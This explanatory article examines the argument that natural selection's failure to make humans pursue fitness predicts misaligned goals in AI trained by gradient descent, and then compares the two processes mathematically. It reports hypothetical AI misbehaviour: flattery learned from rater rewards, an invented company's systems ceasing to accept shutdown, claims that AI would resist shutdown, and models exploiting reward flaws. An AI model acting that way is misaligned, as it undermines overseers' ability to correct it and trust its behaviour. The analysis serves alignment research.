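# Disanalogies between natural selection and gradient descent training

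## Natural selection, gradient descent and the argument that links them

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common because their carriers differ in how well they survive and reproduce. It shaped every living species, including humans. Engineers use gradient descent to train neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. It computes how each of a network's adjustable numbers affects the network's error, then shifts every number slightly to reduce that error. Both processes build complicated systems through many small changes, without anyone specifying the finished parts.

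A long-running argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, compares gradient descent to natural selection. Natural selection produced humans, but humans do not aim to spread their genes. Likewise, the argument goes, an AI system trained by gradient descent may end up with aims other than the ones its developers trained for. The strength of the argument depends on how similar the two processes are, and critics have found many differences between them.

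### How natural selection works

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on whether AI systems will undergo selection, lists them as phenotypic variation (individuals differ), differential fitness (some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves) and heritability (offspring resemble their parents). When all three hold, the traits of parents with more offspring become more common, without any foresight.

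Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use squirrels as a simple example of natural selection in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. Many ancestral squirrels starved in winter, and those with a slight inherited urge to hide nuts starved a little less often. Suppose that one squirrel in a hundred has the urge, that such squirrels leave 5 per cent more offspring than the rest, and that each young squirrel inherits the urge, or its absence, from one parent. The ratio of hoarders to non-hoarders then grows by a factor of 1.05 every generation, and it goes from 1:99 to 99:1 in about 190 generations. The squirrels don't have to understand winter for this to happen,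 because the urge spreads through differences in which squirrels die.

Counting only a squirrel's own young misses part of what makes a gene variant spread, because relatives carry copies of the same variant. Biologists use inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well a genotype spreads by counting both its carrier's offspring and its effect on relatives who share the genes. The measure depends on shared variation within a population, as Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). A person shares some 95 per cent of their genes with any chimpanzee, but a sister counts as one-half related because she has a 50 per cent chance of carrying any given variant that her sibling carries. A variant that leads someone to forgo one child so that a sister can raise three more can spread, since three times one half is more than one. Many writers on AI call this measure the "objective" of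 natural selection. Even a defender of the analogy, replying to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, concedes that this is "somewhat sloppy shorthand".

### How developers train a language model

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Hanada (2026) tells students in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that training a network is conceptually the same as fitting a curve through data points. In both cases, one chooses the form of the formula, defines a loss function that measures how wrong its outputs are, and tunes the parameters until the loss is low. The training objective is the quantity, such as a loss or a reward, that developers set training to improve.

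Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions or trillions of parameters and are usually trained in stages. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris", the model might see the first five words and give "Paris" a probability of 10 per cent. A standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 2.30. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. If the loss would rise at a rate of 0.2 for one parameter, and the step size is 0.01, the procedure lowers that parameter by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. It adjusts every other parameter in the same step, each by its own amount. The model might then give "Paris" a probability of 11 per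 cent, for a loss of 2.21. The procedure repeats with the next piece of text.

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it is not yet a useful assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same training procedure on a much smaller set of example conversations, so that the network learns to answer in that style. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a program that checks whether code runs, or from a second network that predicts which of two answers human raters would prefer. For example, if the model writes both a frank and a flattering reply when a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and raters prefer the flattering one, the update makes flattery more likely.

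Developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring, but they do not choose the parameters that training produces or write down what the model should care about. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likens the work to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA or photosynthesis.

### Proxies and inner misalignment

A proxy is something that correlated with the target during selection or training but may not later. The usual example is the taste for sugar. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, another 2007 essay, describes ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and reproduced, for thousands of generations, until everyone carried the genetic variant behind the taste. Food has changed since then. A modern person with the same taste buds wants chocolate, eats it, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer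 children, so the taste now reduces reproduction instead of increasing it. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for this kind of difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later.

Selection left people with a sweet tooth instead of a plain desire to spread their genes partly because of timing. Animals learned from pleasure and pain for millions of years before any of them could reason about reproduction, and Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that when reasoning did appear, animals used it to get the pleasures they already had. Another reason is that acting on a desire to spread one's genes takes more calculation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes an imaginary child who cares only about its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child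 would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain would learn the same thing without that calculation.

Not all of these explanations apply to AI. Early humans had no way of finding out that genes existed, so a human who cared about fitness would have needed an inborn model of DNA. A language model, however, reads a great deal about helpfulness and honesty in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for either. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution seems to differ from machine learning in this respect.

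The same paper also gives an artificial example. Developers train an agent to navigate mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward during training. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a door, or it may navigate just as skillfully to a red object. The second case is inner misalignment, which is a trained system's pursuit of a goal that differs from its training objective.

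Inner misalignment differs from a badly chosen objective. In the maze, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. If raters reward flattery and the model learns to flatter, it has learned the objective it was given, and the developers should have scored the answers differently.

### The argument

The human case has two levels. The outer process, natural selection, slowly shaped a learner. The inner process, the learning and planning that a brain does within one life, then determined what the learner did. Proponents of the argument see the same two levels in AI, with gradient descent as the outer process and whatever reasoning the trained network does as the inner one. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

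1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by one standard, inclusive genetic fitness. Gene variants spread to the extent that they raised it.
2. This process produced brains that learn, plan and pursue goals.
3. Those brains do not pursue fitness as such. People value sex, food, status, children and much else that went along with fitness in the ancestral environment.
4. When people gained new options, such as contraception and artificial sweeteners, they used them to get what they valued, sometimes at the expense of fitness.
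5. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: it changes the inside of a system according to how well the system's behaviour scores, and nobody specifies the goals that result.
6. Therefore a system that developers train on X need not want X, and the difference may stay hidden until the system meets situations unlike its training.

The claim that people do not pursue fitness as such looks like the safest of these premises. In an Alignment Forum post, Soares (writing as So8res) calls it "hopefully uncontroversial" that humans regularly trade other values off against fitness. But he wrote the post because people had been disputing this, and they still disagree about what contraception and birth rates show. Even if the first four premises are all true, they imply nothing about AI without the fifth, which has to extend the conclusion from biology to machine learning.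 Most critics attack that fifth premise. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, for instance, accepts that evolution left people content to use condoms but denies that training a model is much like evolution in the wild.

### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky's two essays, published within three days of each other in November 2007, are about where human values came from, not about training neural networks. The first essay's central idea is that an organism carries out the adaptations it inherited, whether or not they still serve reproduction. It takes this idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, citing their 1992 essay on the foundations of culture. The second describes the outcome as "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." Yudkowsky was glad of the splintering because the shards include love, music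 and curiosity. The worry about AI is that humans could end up in natural selection's position, producing systems that do not pursue the standard that shaped them.

Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a claim about machine learning in 2019. They call the outer process a base optimizer and a learned system that itself searches for good actions a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"). They call the task of matching the two optimizers' goals the inner alignment problem. Training searches for the parameters whose resulting behaviour scores highest on the training objective, B, while the system chooses the behaviour that scores highest on its own goal, M. The difficulty arises because B depends only on behaviour, so any M that leads to the same behaviour in training earns the same score, and training cannot directly select the right one.

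"Risks from Learned Optimization" also asks why training would produce an inner process with goals, since a network might get by on fixed habits. Suppose the outer process can do a total amount of work P, and the system must handle N kinds of situation that each call for different behaviour. Building a system that can do x units of problem-solving for itself takes f(x) of that work, and the rest is divided among the N situations. The total effort that bears on any one situation is then (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second does not, so varied tasks favour systems that work things out on the spot. The paper illustrates this by contrasting plants, which have simple fixed responses, with animals that have nervous systems. This is a toy model, and the paper acknowledges that many of its assumptions are questionable.

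They also say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy with evolution "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, an existence proof. Their case rests mainly on the more abstract reasoning.

That caution was gone by 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that MIRI now hosts, Yudkowsky treated human evolution as the only observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence, and therefore as the best available evidence. He argued that even very thorough training on an exact and simple loss function does not create a system that keeps pursuing that function in new circumstances, and that this "is what happened in the only case we know about". He anticipated the reply that gradient descent has a wider information channel than the genome, and regarded it as a way of explaining away the one relevant case.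 In the same year, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* used the evolution of humans from apes as the "central analogy" for the sharp left turn, a predicted event in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general while the training that kept it aligned fails to carry over.

The most widely read version of the argument is chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its stock example is sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value that people invented to satisfy a taste for nutritious food. Nobody watching early humans would have predicted it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's eventual preferences to be as hard to predict. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summarized the argument by saying that the small gap between what our ancestors enjoyed and what was good for them became large once technology could produce Oreos and Doritos.

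The chapter's online material adds an example from current AI, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. The example is less clear than they suggest. Where raters' approval *is* the training objective, a model that seeks approval pursues exactly what its training rewarded, and the mismatch is between the reward and what the developers intended. To show inner misalignment, one would need a model that flatters even where flattery had lowered its reward in training.

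The two authors also do not claim that the processes are the same. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, says that natural selection had to work through a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. This difference makes them pessimistic, because genuine friendship and honesty may have been simple solutions that suited a small genome, and gradient descent has room for many others.

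### Three strengths of conclusion

"Need not want X" is a modest conclusion, and people who accept all the premises go on to draw very different ones from them.

The weakest claim is that a mismatch is possible. One real case of the right kind is enough to show this, and Hubinger and colleagues draw little more than this from evolution. They wrote that the machine-learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether later ones would. Their maze example supports the same conclusion without relying on biology, so someone who rejects the analogy outright can still accept that mismatches may happen.

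A stronger conclusion is that a mismatch is the usual outcome unless developers prevent it. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sums up the reasoning: in the one case we have of a process creating general intelligence, the creature's target differed from the process's, and "Therefore, alignment doesn't happen by default." A single case is weak evidence for a claim about what usually happens. Proponents also argue from the number of possible goals. If many goals fit the training data equally well and only one is intended, then most systems that do well in training will have some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues reason this way, and Yudkowsky adds that the first workable solutions a limited search finds will not be ones that have adopted the objective as their own goal. Both arguments depend on which goals gradient descent tends to find first, which we cannot determine from human history.

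The strongest conclusion is that a mismatch is nearly certain and will be catastrophic. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Rob Bensinger and colleagues hold that artificial superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals" and that the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build it with anything like present methods. By "wrong" they mean more than slightly off. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people would count as a success.

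To reach this conclusion, the argument needs further premises that are unrelated to the examples of sugar and condoms. The mismatch has to be large enough to matter, the developers have to miss it or fail to repair it, and the system has to be both able and inclined to act against them. MIRI argues for these premises separately. It holds, for example, that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist being shut down. Evolution is a poor guide to whether developers would catch the problem, because natural selection involved no one who could inspect the result and start again. Soares grants that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee such difficulties and adjust the training, but says that no current proposal looks hopeful.

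### Goals and sudden gains in ability

A separate argument from the same history concerns how fast a trained system's abilities will grow, rather than what the system will pursue. Quintin Pope, a critic of the argument, summarizes it in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*: evolution built human minds, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, so gradient descent may also build a system that gains abilities faster than gradient descent can add them. Pope answers that human abilities jumped for reasons specific to evolution.

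The two claims are independent. A system could have the wrong goal but improve slowly, which would give its developers many chances to notice the problem. It is also possible for a system to improve very quickly and have acceptable goals.

The sharp left turn argument links natural selection to gradient descent. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness late and quickly, with a burst of technology that included contraception. This did not happen as soon as humans took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion. Soares explains why ability might carry over to new situations when good goals do not. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and mistaken beliefs cause failures in any environment, but nothing comparable steers a system's goals back towards the ones its developers intended.

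Soares illustrates the danger with an invented company, OpenMind, whose systems follow instructions, let operators remove them from video games and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the systems' abilities increase sharply, and the training that made them accept shutdown stops working. On this view, good behaviour before the increase is weak evidence of good behaviour after it, so the prediction is hard to test. Soares acknowledges that most of the evidence that could have given advance warning is already available, and that people who doubt the argument now are "liable to remain skeptical until it's too late".

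## Theory: how each process changes what it acts on

The argument's fifth premise is that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters. One way to examine this premise is to write each process as an update rule, a formula that gives a system's next state from its current one.

### The two update rules

For gradient descent the rule is

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of the network's parameters before the step, θ′ is the list after it, and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists one slope per parameter, such as the 0.2 in the "Paris" example. The step size α, 0.01 in that example, is a small number that the developer picks. Developers usually compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

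Biologists have a similar formula for the average traits of a population. Russell Lande developed it in the 1970s by joining statistics from plant and animal breeding to the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson's adaptive landscape, a map on which height stands for fitness, as Svensson (2023) recounts. Lande's equation is

Δz̄ = Gβ

z̄ is the set of the population's average values for each trait, such as leg length, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages over one generation. The selection gradient, β, has one slope per trait. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of the theory, defines it as the derivative of log mean fitness with respect to the mean trait, or β = ∂ ln W̄/∂z̄, where W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The genetic covariance matrix, G, is a square table whose diagonal entries give the heritable variation in each trait. The other entries measure how far the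 genes that raise one trait also raise another.

β corresponds to the gradient, with the sign reversed because selection increases fitness while training reduces loss. G takes the place of the step size, but it is a table instead of one number, and nobody chooses it. Because the table includes covariances between traits, a trait can change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. Suppose that selection favours longer legs and shorter arms, with slopes of 0.2 and −0.1 when we measure both traits in standard deviations. Each trait has a heritable variance of 0.5, and the covariance between them is 0.4 because many genes lengthen all four limbs. Legs then change by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.06 standard deviations, and arms change by 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.03, so the arms grow longer although selection favours shorter ones. Plain gradient descent never does this in a single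 step, because it moves each parameter against that parameter's own slope.

The effect also occurs in living worms. In *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023) kept three populations of the nematode *C. elegans* in gradually rising salt for 35 generations, then at a constant high level for 15 more. They tracked body size and six measures of movement. Measurements on the ancestral population predicted the overall direction in which the traits evolved together, but single traits did not always move the way selection favoured. About three quarters of the ancestral genetic variation lay along one combination of traits, which only partly matched the combination under selection. Lande's equation can fail when selection acts on a trait that nobody measured, and G itself changes as a population evolves.

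### A formula that fits nearly everything

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) offers a general reason why the two rules look alike. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, starts from the Price equation, an identity that splits any change in an average into parts. The part due to selection is the covariance between a trait and relative fitness, which equals the variance of the trait times the slope of relative fitness on the trait. The nut-hoarding squirrels show why the variance matters. When one squirrel in a hundred hoards, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and a 5 per cent advantage raises the hoarders' share by about 0.05 percentage points in a generation. When half hoard, the variance is 0.25, and the same advantage raises their share by 1.2 points.

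Frank generalizes this to Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M scales the movement in each direction. The term b covers extras such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, and ξ is noise. In Lande's equation, M is G. In plain gradient descent, M scales every direction equally. Adam, a widely used variant, gives each parameter its own scale based on its past gradients and adds momentum.

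The formula also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, and Frank describes it as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. Having this form therefore can't explain why a process produces minds with unintended goals. Frank's more useful point for the analogy is that natural processes set the metric in biology, while in machine learning a person chooses it or chooses how to calculate it.

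### Mutation and selection as noisy gradient descent

The link is tighter for one simple way of evolving a network, which repeatedly adds a small random number to every parameter. If the loss falls, the change is kept. If the loss rises, the change is kept only with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that as the mutations become very small, the parameters change at the rate −(kσ²/2)∇L plus random noise, where σ is the size of the mutations and k sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. Apart from the noise, this is gradient descent with a step size of kσ²/2. A stricter version, which keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, moves in the same direction on average, but the length of its steps no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

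Whitelam and colleagues then tested the strict version on networks that learned a sine curve, averaging 1,000 runs of a 90-parameter network and 100 runs of a 7,489-parameter network. In both cases the averaged parameters were close to those gradient descent produced, while single runs fluctuated around them. The match breaks down when mutations are large, and the proof does not cover populations of interacting networks. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, report a similar equivalence, also in a limit. Human evolution was a single run, so a result about the average of many runs applies to it only loosely.

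Alignment researchers have debated a similar proof about natural selection itself, in a very simplified form. A parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent, with a probability that rises with its fitness advantage. A small mutation of length m changes fitness by m × s × cos φ, where s is the steepness of the fitness landscape and φ is the angle between the mutation and the uphill direction. Mutations to either side are equally likely, so their sideways parts cancel on average. Uphill mutations win more often than downhill ones, so an uphill part remains, and the average step points exactly along the gradient. The proof needs six assumptions:

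- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome. In nature it depends on the environment and on the rest of the population. For example, sons are worth more to a parent when males are scarce.
- The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers. Real genomes are sequences of discrete letters, and their length changes.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction. Real mutations are not, which biases the average step.
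- Mutations are infinitesimally small.
- The population never has more than two members.
- Individuals do not mix their genes.

A second version of the proof drops the last two assumptions. The population can be any size, as long as genes eventually mix through all of it, so that every mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears. This condition rules out the formation of new species.

### Whether the equivalence means much

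Critics of the proof object to calling the two processes equivalent, because the randomness in SGD comes from sampling the data and has a structure that mutation lacks. Suppose two parameters have equal slopes on every example, and those slopes average to zero. SGD then moves both parameters up on some batches and both down on others, but in the simplified model they drift independently. The selection rule in that model also determines how the step size depends on the steepness of the landscape, whereas in SGD the developer sets α separately.

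Defenders of the proof reply that varying the environment would produce correlated changes in the model too. They add that Adam and other standard methods also alter the step size, and that such details probably don't affect the conclusions people draw from the analogy. The critics answer that engineers keep inventing such methods because the details change how fast training goes and what kind of solution it finds.

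The critics' better argument is based on symmetry. When mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, the gradient is the only special direction in the problem, so the average step must follow it. By this standard, almost any method that makes small changes and tests them is equivalent to gradient descent. The proof confirms that both processes make local improvements, which few people doubted.

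The two sides also disagree about saddle points, places where the landscape is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. A population spread around such a point can split into groups that head down different sides and eventually become separate species, while a network in training is a single point and takes one route. The second version of the proof assumes that populations don't split, and critics object that this leaves out a basic feature of populations. Defenders say that speciation is irrelevant to predicting what a trained network will be like. They seem to be right, since the human case also concerns just one lineage.

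A bigger limitation is that all these results compare two ways of searching the same landscape. Whitelam and colleagues point out that where their correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same network, so their results generalize in the same way. But natural selection adjusted genomes, from which human brains grew and then learned. If it had adjusted the connections in those brains directly, the equivalence would strongly support the analogy. Extending the equivalence to the trained mind requires a further argument about what a network's parameters correspond to.

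### Credit assignment

Two processes can move in the same direction on average but differ greatly in how closely a single step follows that direction. The difference comes from credit assignment, which is working out which parts of a system caused a good or bad result so that those parts can be changed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, does this by working backwards through the network from the error.

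Suppose a network with four parameters multiplies its input x by w₁ and w₂, multiplies the results by v₁ and v₂ respectively, and adds the two products, so its output is v₁w₁x + v₂w₂x. If x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −1, the output is 6 − 1 = 5. If the right answer is 4, the output is 1 too high. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is 0.5 and its slope with respect to the output is 1. The slope for v₁ is therefore 2, the number v₁ multiplies, and the slope for v₂ is likewise 1. The slope for w₁ is 3, because w₁ affects the output through v₁. The slope for w₂ is −1, because v₂ is negative, so raising w₂ lowers the output.

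With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent changes w₁ to 1.97, w₂ to 1.01, v₁ to 2.98 and v₂ to −1.01, and the output falls from 5 to 4.85. One example gave each parameter its own signal, but these signals are exact only for that example, and other examples may change the parameters in different directions. Even with billions of parameters, finding all the slopes takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

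Now suppose that we change all four parameters at random and keep the changes if the loss falls. We raise w₁ and w₂ by 0.01 and lower v₁ and v₂ by 0.01. The loss falls by about 0.01, so we keep all four changes. But the change to w₁ alone would have raised the loss by about 0.03, and the other three lowered it by about 0.04. We can't separate these effects because we measure only the loss of the whole network. Harmful gene variants can spread in the same way when they are close to helpful ones on a chromosome, and sexual reproduction takes generations to separate them.

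The problem grows with the number of parameters, d. The d squared components of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1, and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. If we turn the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the first squared component is the squared cosine of the angle between the random direction and the gradient. This squared cosine therefore averages 1/d, which is a quarter with four parameters. With 7 billion parameters, the cosine itself is typically about 1/84,000, so a random step typically changes the loss about 84,000 times less than a gradient step of the same length, and it is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it.

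### Evolution strategies on language models

Several groups have trained large language models by random perturbation, although these figures imply that it should be impossible. They use evolution strategies, methods that make many slightly different copies of a network by perturbing its parameters at random, score each copy, and shift the parameters towards the perturbations that scored well. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues showed that such a method could compete with reinforcement learning on control tasks and video games. The networks in that early work had at most a few million parameters, and researchers used populations of 10,000 copies or more. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per step. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this as breaking a long-held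 assumption that populations had to number in the thousands.

Evolution strategies update the parameters by Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where α sets the step size, N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random perturbation of copy i, and Zᵢ is that copy's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Because the Zᵢ average to zero, the average of Zᵢεᵢ is the covariance between reward score and perturbation. The update is therefore the selection term of the Price equation for a population that varies equally in every direction. This makes evolution strategies more like selection in a freely mixing population than one might expect from their use of a central computer. However, the computer also rebuilds the whole population around the new average at each step.

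Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run but tuned them for each reinforcement-learning run. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
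|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Reinforcement learning also had just one reward for each whole answer, so these results do not show that random perturbation beats an exact gradient. Backpropagation can identify which parameters made a given word likely, but not which words earned the reward, and Qiu and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to try another method. Pretraining gives a separate error for every word, so in this respect reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than pretraining is.

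### Why it works despite the odds

The explanation is that the 1/d figure measures an angle, while progress depends on how much harm the misdirected movement does. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits each update into a useful part along the gradient and a useless part at right angles to it. If the rewards are free of noise and the landscape is a plain slope, the useful part has an expected length of α, regardless of the number of copies. The useless part has a length of about α√((d − 1)/N). With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 units in useless directions for each unit along the gradient.

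That movement does harm only where the landscape curves. In a simplified form of their model, the expected gain in reward per step is

α‖g‖ − (α²/2N) tr(Q)

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope and tr(Q) is the downward curvature added up over all directions. The number of parameters does not appear on its own. If the reward is nearly flat in most directions, the model can wander a long way in them at little cost. On a Sudoku task, Dailey and colleagues found that the improvement per step stopped growing at about 30 copies, because averaging over that many had already made the penalty small.

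Partway through training, all 30 copies were worse than the model they came from, yet combining them still improved the model. A lineage that kept only its fittest member would have stayed where it was, because the fittest member was the original model. Combining the copies worked because random perturbations in so many dimensions all have almost the same length. Every copy therefore loses about the same amount to curvature, and the remaining differences between copies show which directions slope upwards. Moving the model a smaller distance in only the best copy's direction also worked, but less well than combining all 30.

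*Hyper-ES* (2026) disputes that small populations are enough. It argues that the useful part of the update is so small that the direct method is "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, and proposes searching far fewer dimensions. The results on Countdown and Sudoku are hard to reconcile with the claim that the method is ineffective. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace much of the disagreement about population size to the reward. When the reward is a graded loss, one perturbation per step can be enough, while right-or-wrong rewards often seem to need about 30, partly because of how researchers rescale the scores.

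Most of this work also begins with a model that gradient descent has already trained. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes pretraining a language model with an evolution strategy, but reports that this was feasible only with large populations. The fine-tuning results therefore show that crude credit assignment can adjust an existing model with little compute, but they provide much less evidence about training one from scratch.

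This drift can be measured in the finished models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) predicted how far two models would drift if their parameters moved in a random walk, and the observed drift was within 4 per cent of the prediction. Gradient-based reinforcement learning did not follow this pattern. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that evolution strategies moved four models 41 to 44 times farther from their starting points than reinforcement learning did, and suggests that part of this movement has little effect on reward. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) measured a difference of about 1,000 times in another set-up, and the models progressively lost existing skills. Drift that does not reduce performance on the training task may still damage something that the training does not measure.

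### Which shared properties the argument needs

Natural selection and gradient descent both make small changes to what already exists, and each step depends on the slope at the present point, not on where later steps will lead. Both respond to how well a system performs, regardless of why.

These properties are enough to support the claim that a mismatch is possible. In the maze where every door is red, backpropagation computes exactly how to increase the reward, but the reward is the same whether the agent pursues doors or redness. Better credit assignment therefore does not determine which goal the agent acquires.

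The claim that a mismatch is the *usual* outcome also depends on which of the equally high-scoring systems a process tends to reach, and this can vary with the update rule. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models to give concise answers, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, while those trained with evolution strategies kept behaving reasonably. If two methods can differ this much on the same kind of network, human evolution, which worked on genomes, is weak evidence about the goals that gradient descent tends to produce.

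Finer credit assignment should help developers correct unwanted side effects. In the earlier example, natural selection lengthened the arms as a side effect of lengthening the legs. Gradient descent corrects such side effects as soon as they raise the loss. However, it does not remove an unintended goal that leaves the training loss unchanged, because the slope that would remove it is zero.

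## Theory: how much information the genome and the network can hold

Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how much information they can store. Anything selection passes on about how to build a human has to fit in the genome, while gradient descent directly adjusts a network's weights, the parameters that set how strongly its units affect one another. Both sides of the debate agree that this difference is large but draw opposite conclusions from it.

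### Genome, brain and model sizes

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes at most 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The useful content is smaller and much harder to estimate. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, note that at least 7 per cent of the human sequence is under purifying selection, which means that small changes there usually reduce fitness. They put the whole genome at 700 megabytes, and 7 per cent of that is 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books.

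They also explain why such counts are unreliable. In a hypothetical genome of 5 million sites where every site changes the effect of every other, a population that starts from a random sequence would get stuck after about 17 helpful mutations, when any further single change would reduce fitness. Counting protected sites would attribute 10 million bits to selection, although selection determined almost none of the sequence. Counts can also be too low. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that selection may be too weak to detect at any one site and still store a good deal of information across thousands of them.

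A common estimate is that the brain can hold 100 trillion bits, one for each synapse (a connection between two neurons). *Lost in translation*, an article on how similar brains can be, calls the assumptions behind this figure implausible, since a synapse can hold more than one bit and neurons differ in more than their wiring. Just listing which neuron each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, because the brain has about 86 billion neurons.

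Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading AI models, but Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is known to have 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes. This figure also overstates the useful information, because developers can often round weights to 8 or even 4 bits with little loss.

| | Basis | Bits | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome, total | 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits | 6 billion | Firm ceiling |
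| Human genome, under purifying selection | At least 7 per cent of the total | 0.4 billion | Rough |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion weights at 16 bits | 6.5 trillion | Exact for storage, too high for content |
| Human brain | 100 trillion synapses at 1 bit | 100 trillion | Order of magnitude at best |

By these figures, the model can hold about 1,000 times as much information as the genome, and the brain about 17,000 times as much. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone, because the genome is too small to specify it. This argument applies only to detail without a pattern, since a short rule can generate a large, regular structure. We therefore cannot infer from the gap alone how much of an animal's behaviour its genes can determine.

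### How fast selection can add information

Selection adds information by eliminating possibilities, and eliminating half of them adds one bit. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) gives the example of parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive to reproduce. One in eight survives, so selection adds at most 3 bits per generation. This limit covers every trait under selection in the whole species. Yudkowsky estimated that a realistic figure for mammals is about 1 bit per generation.

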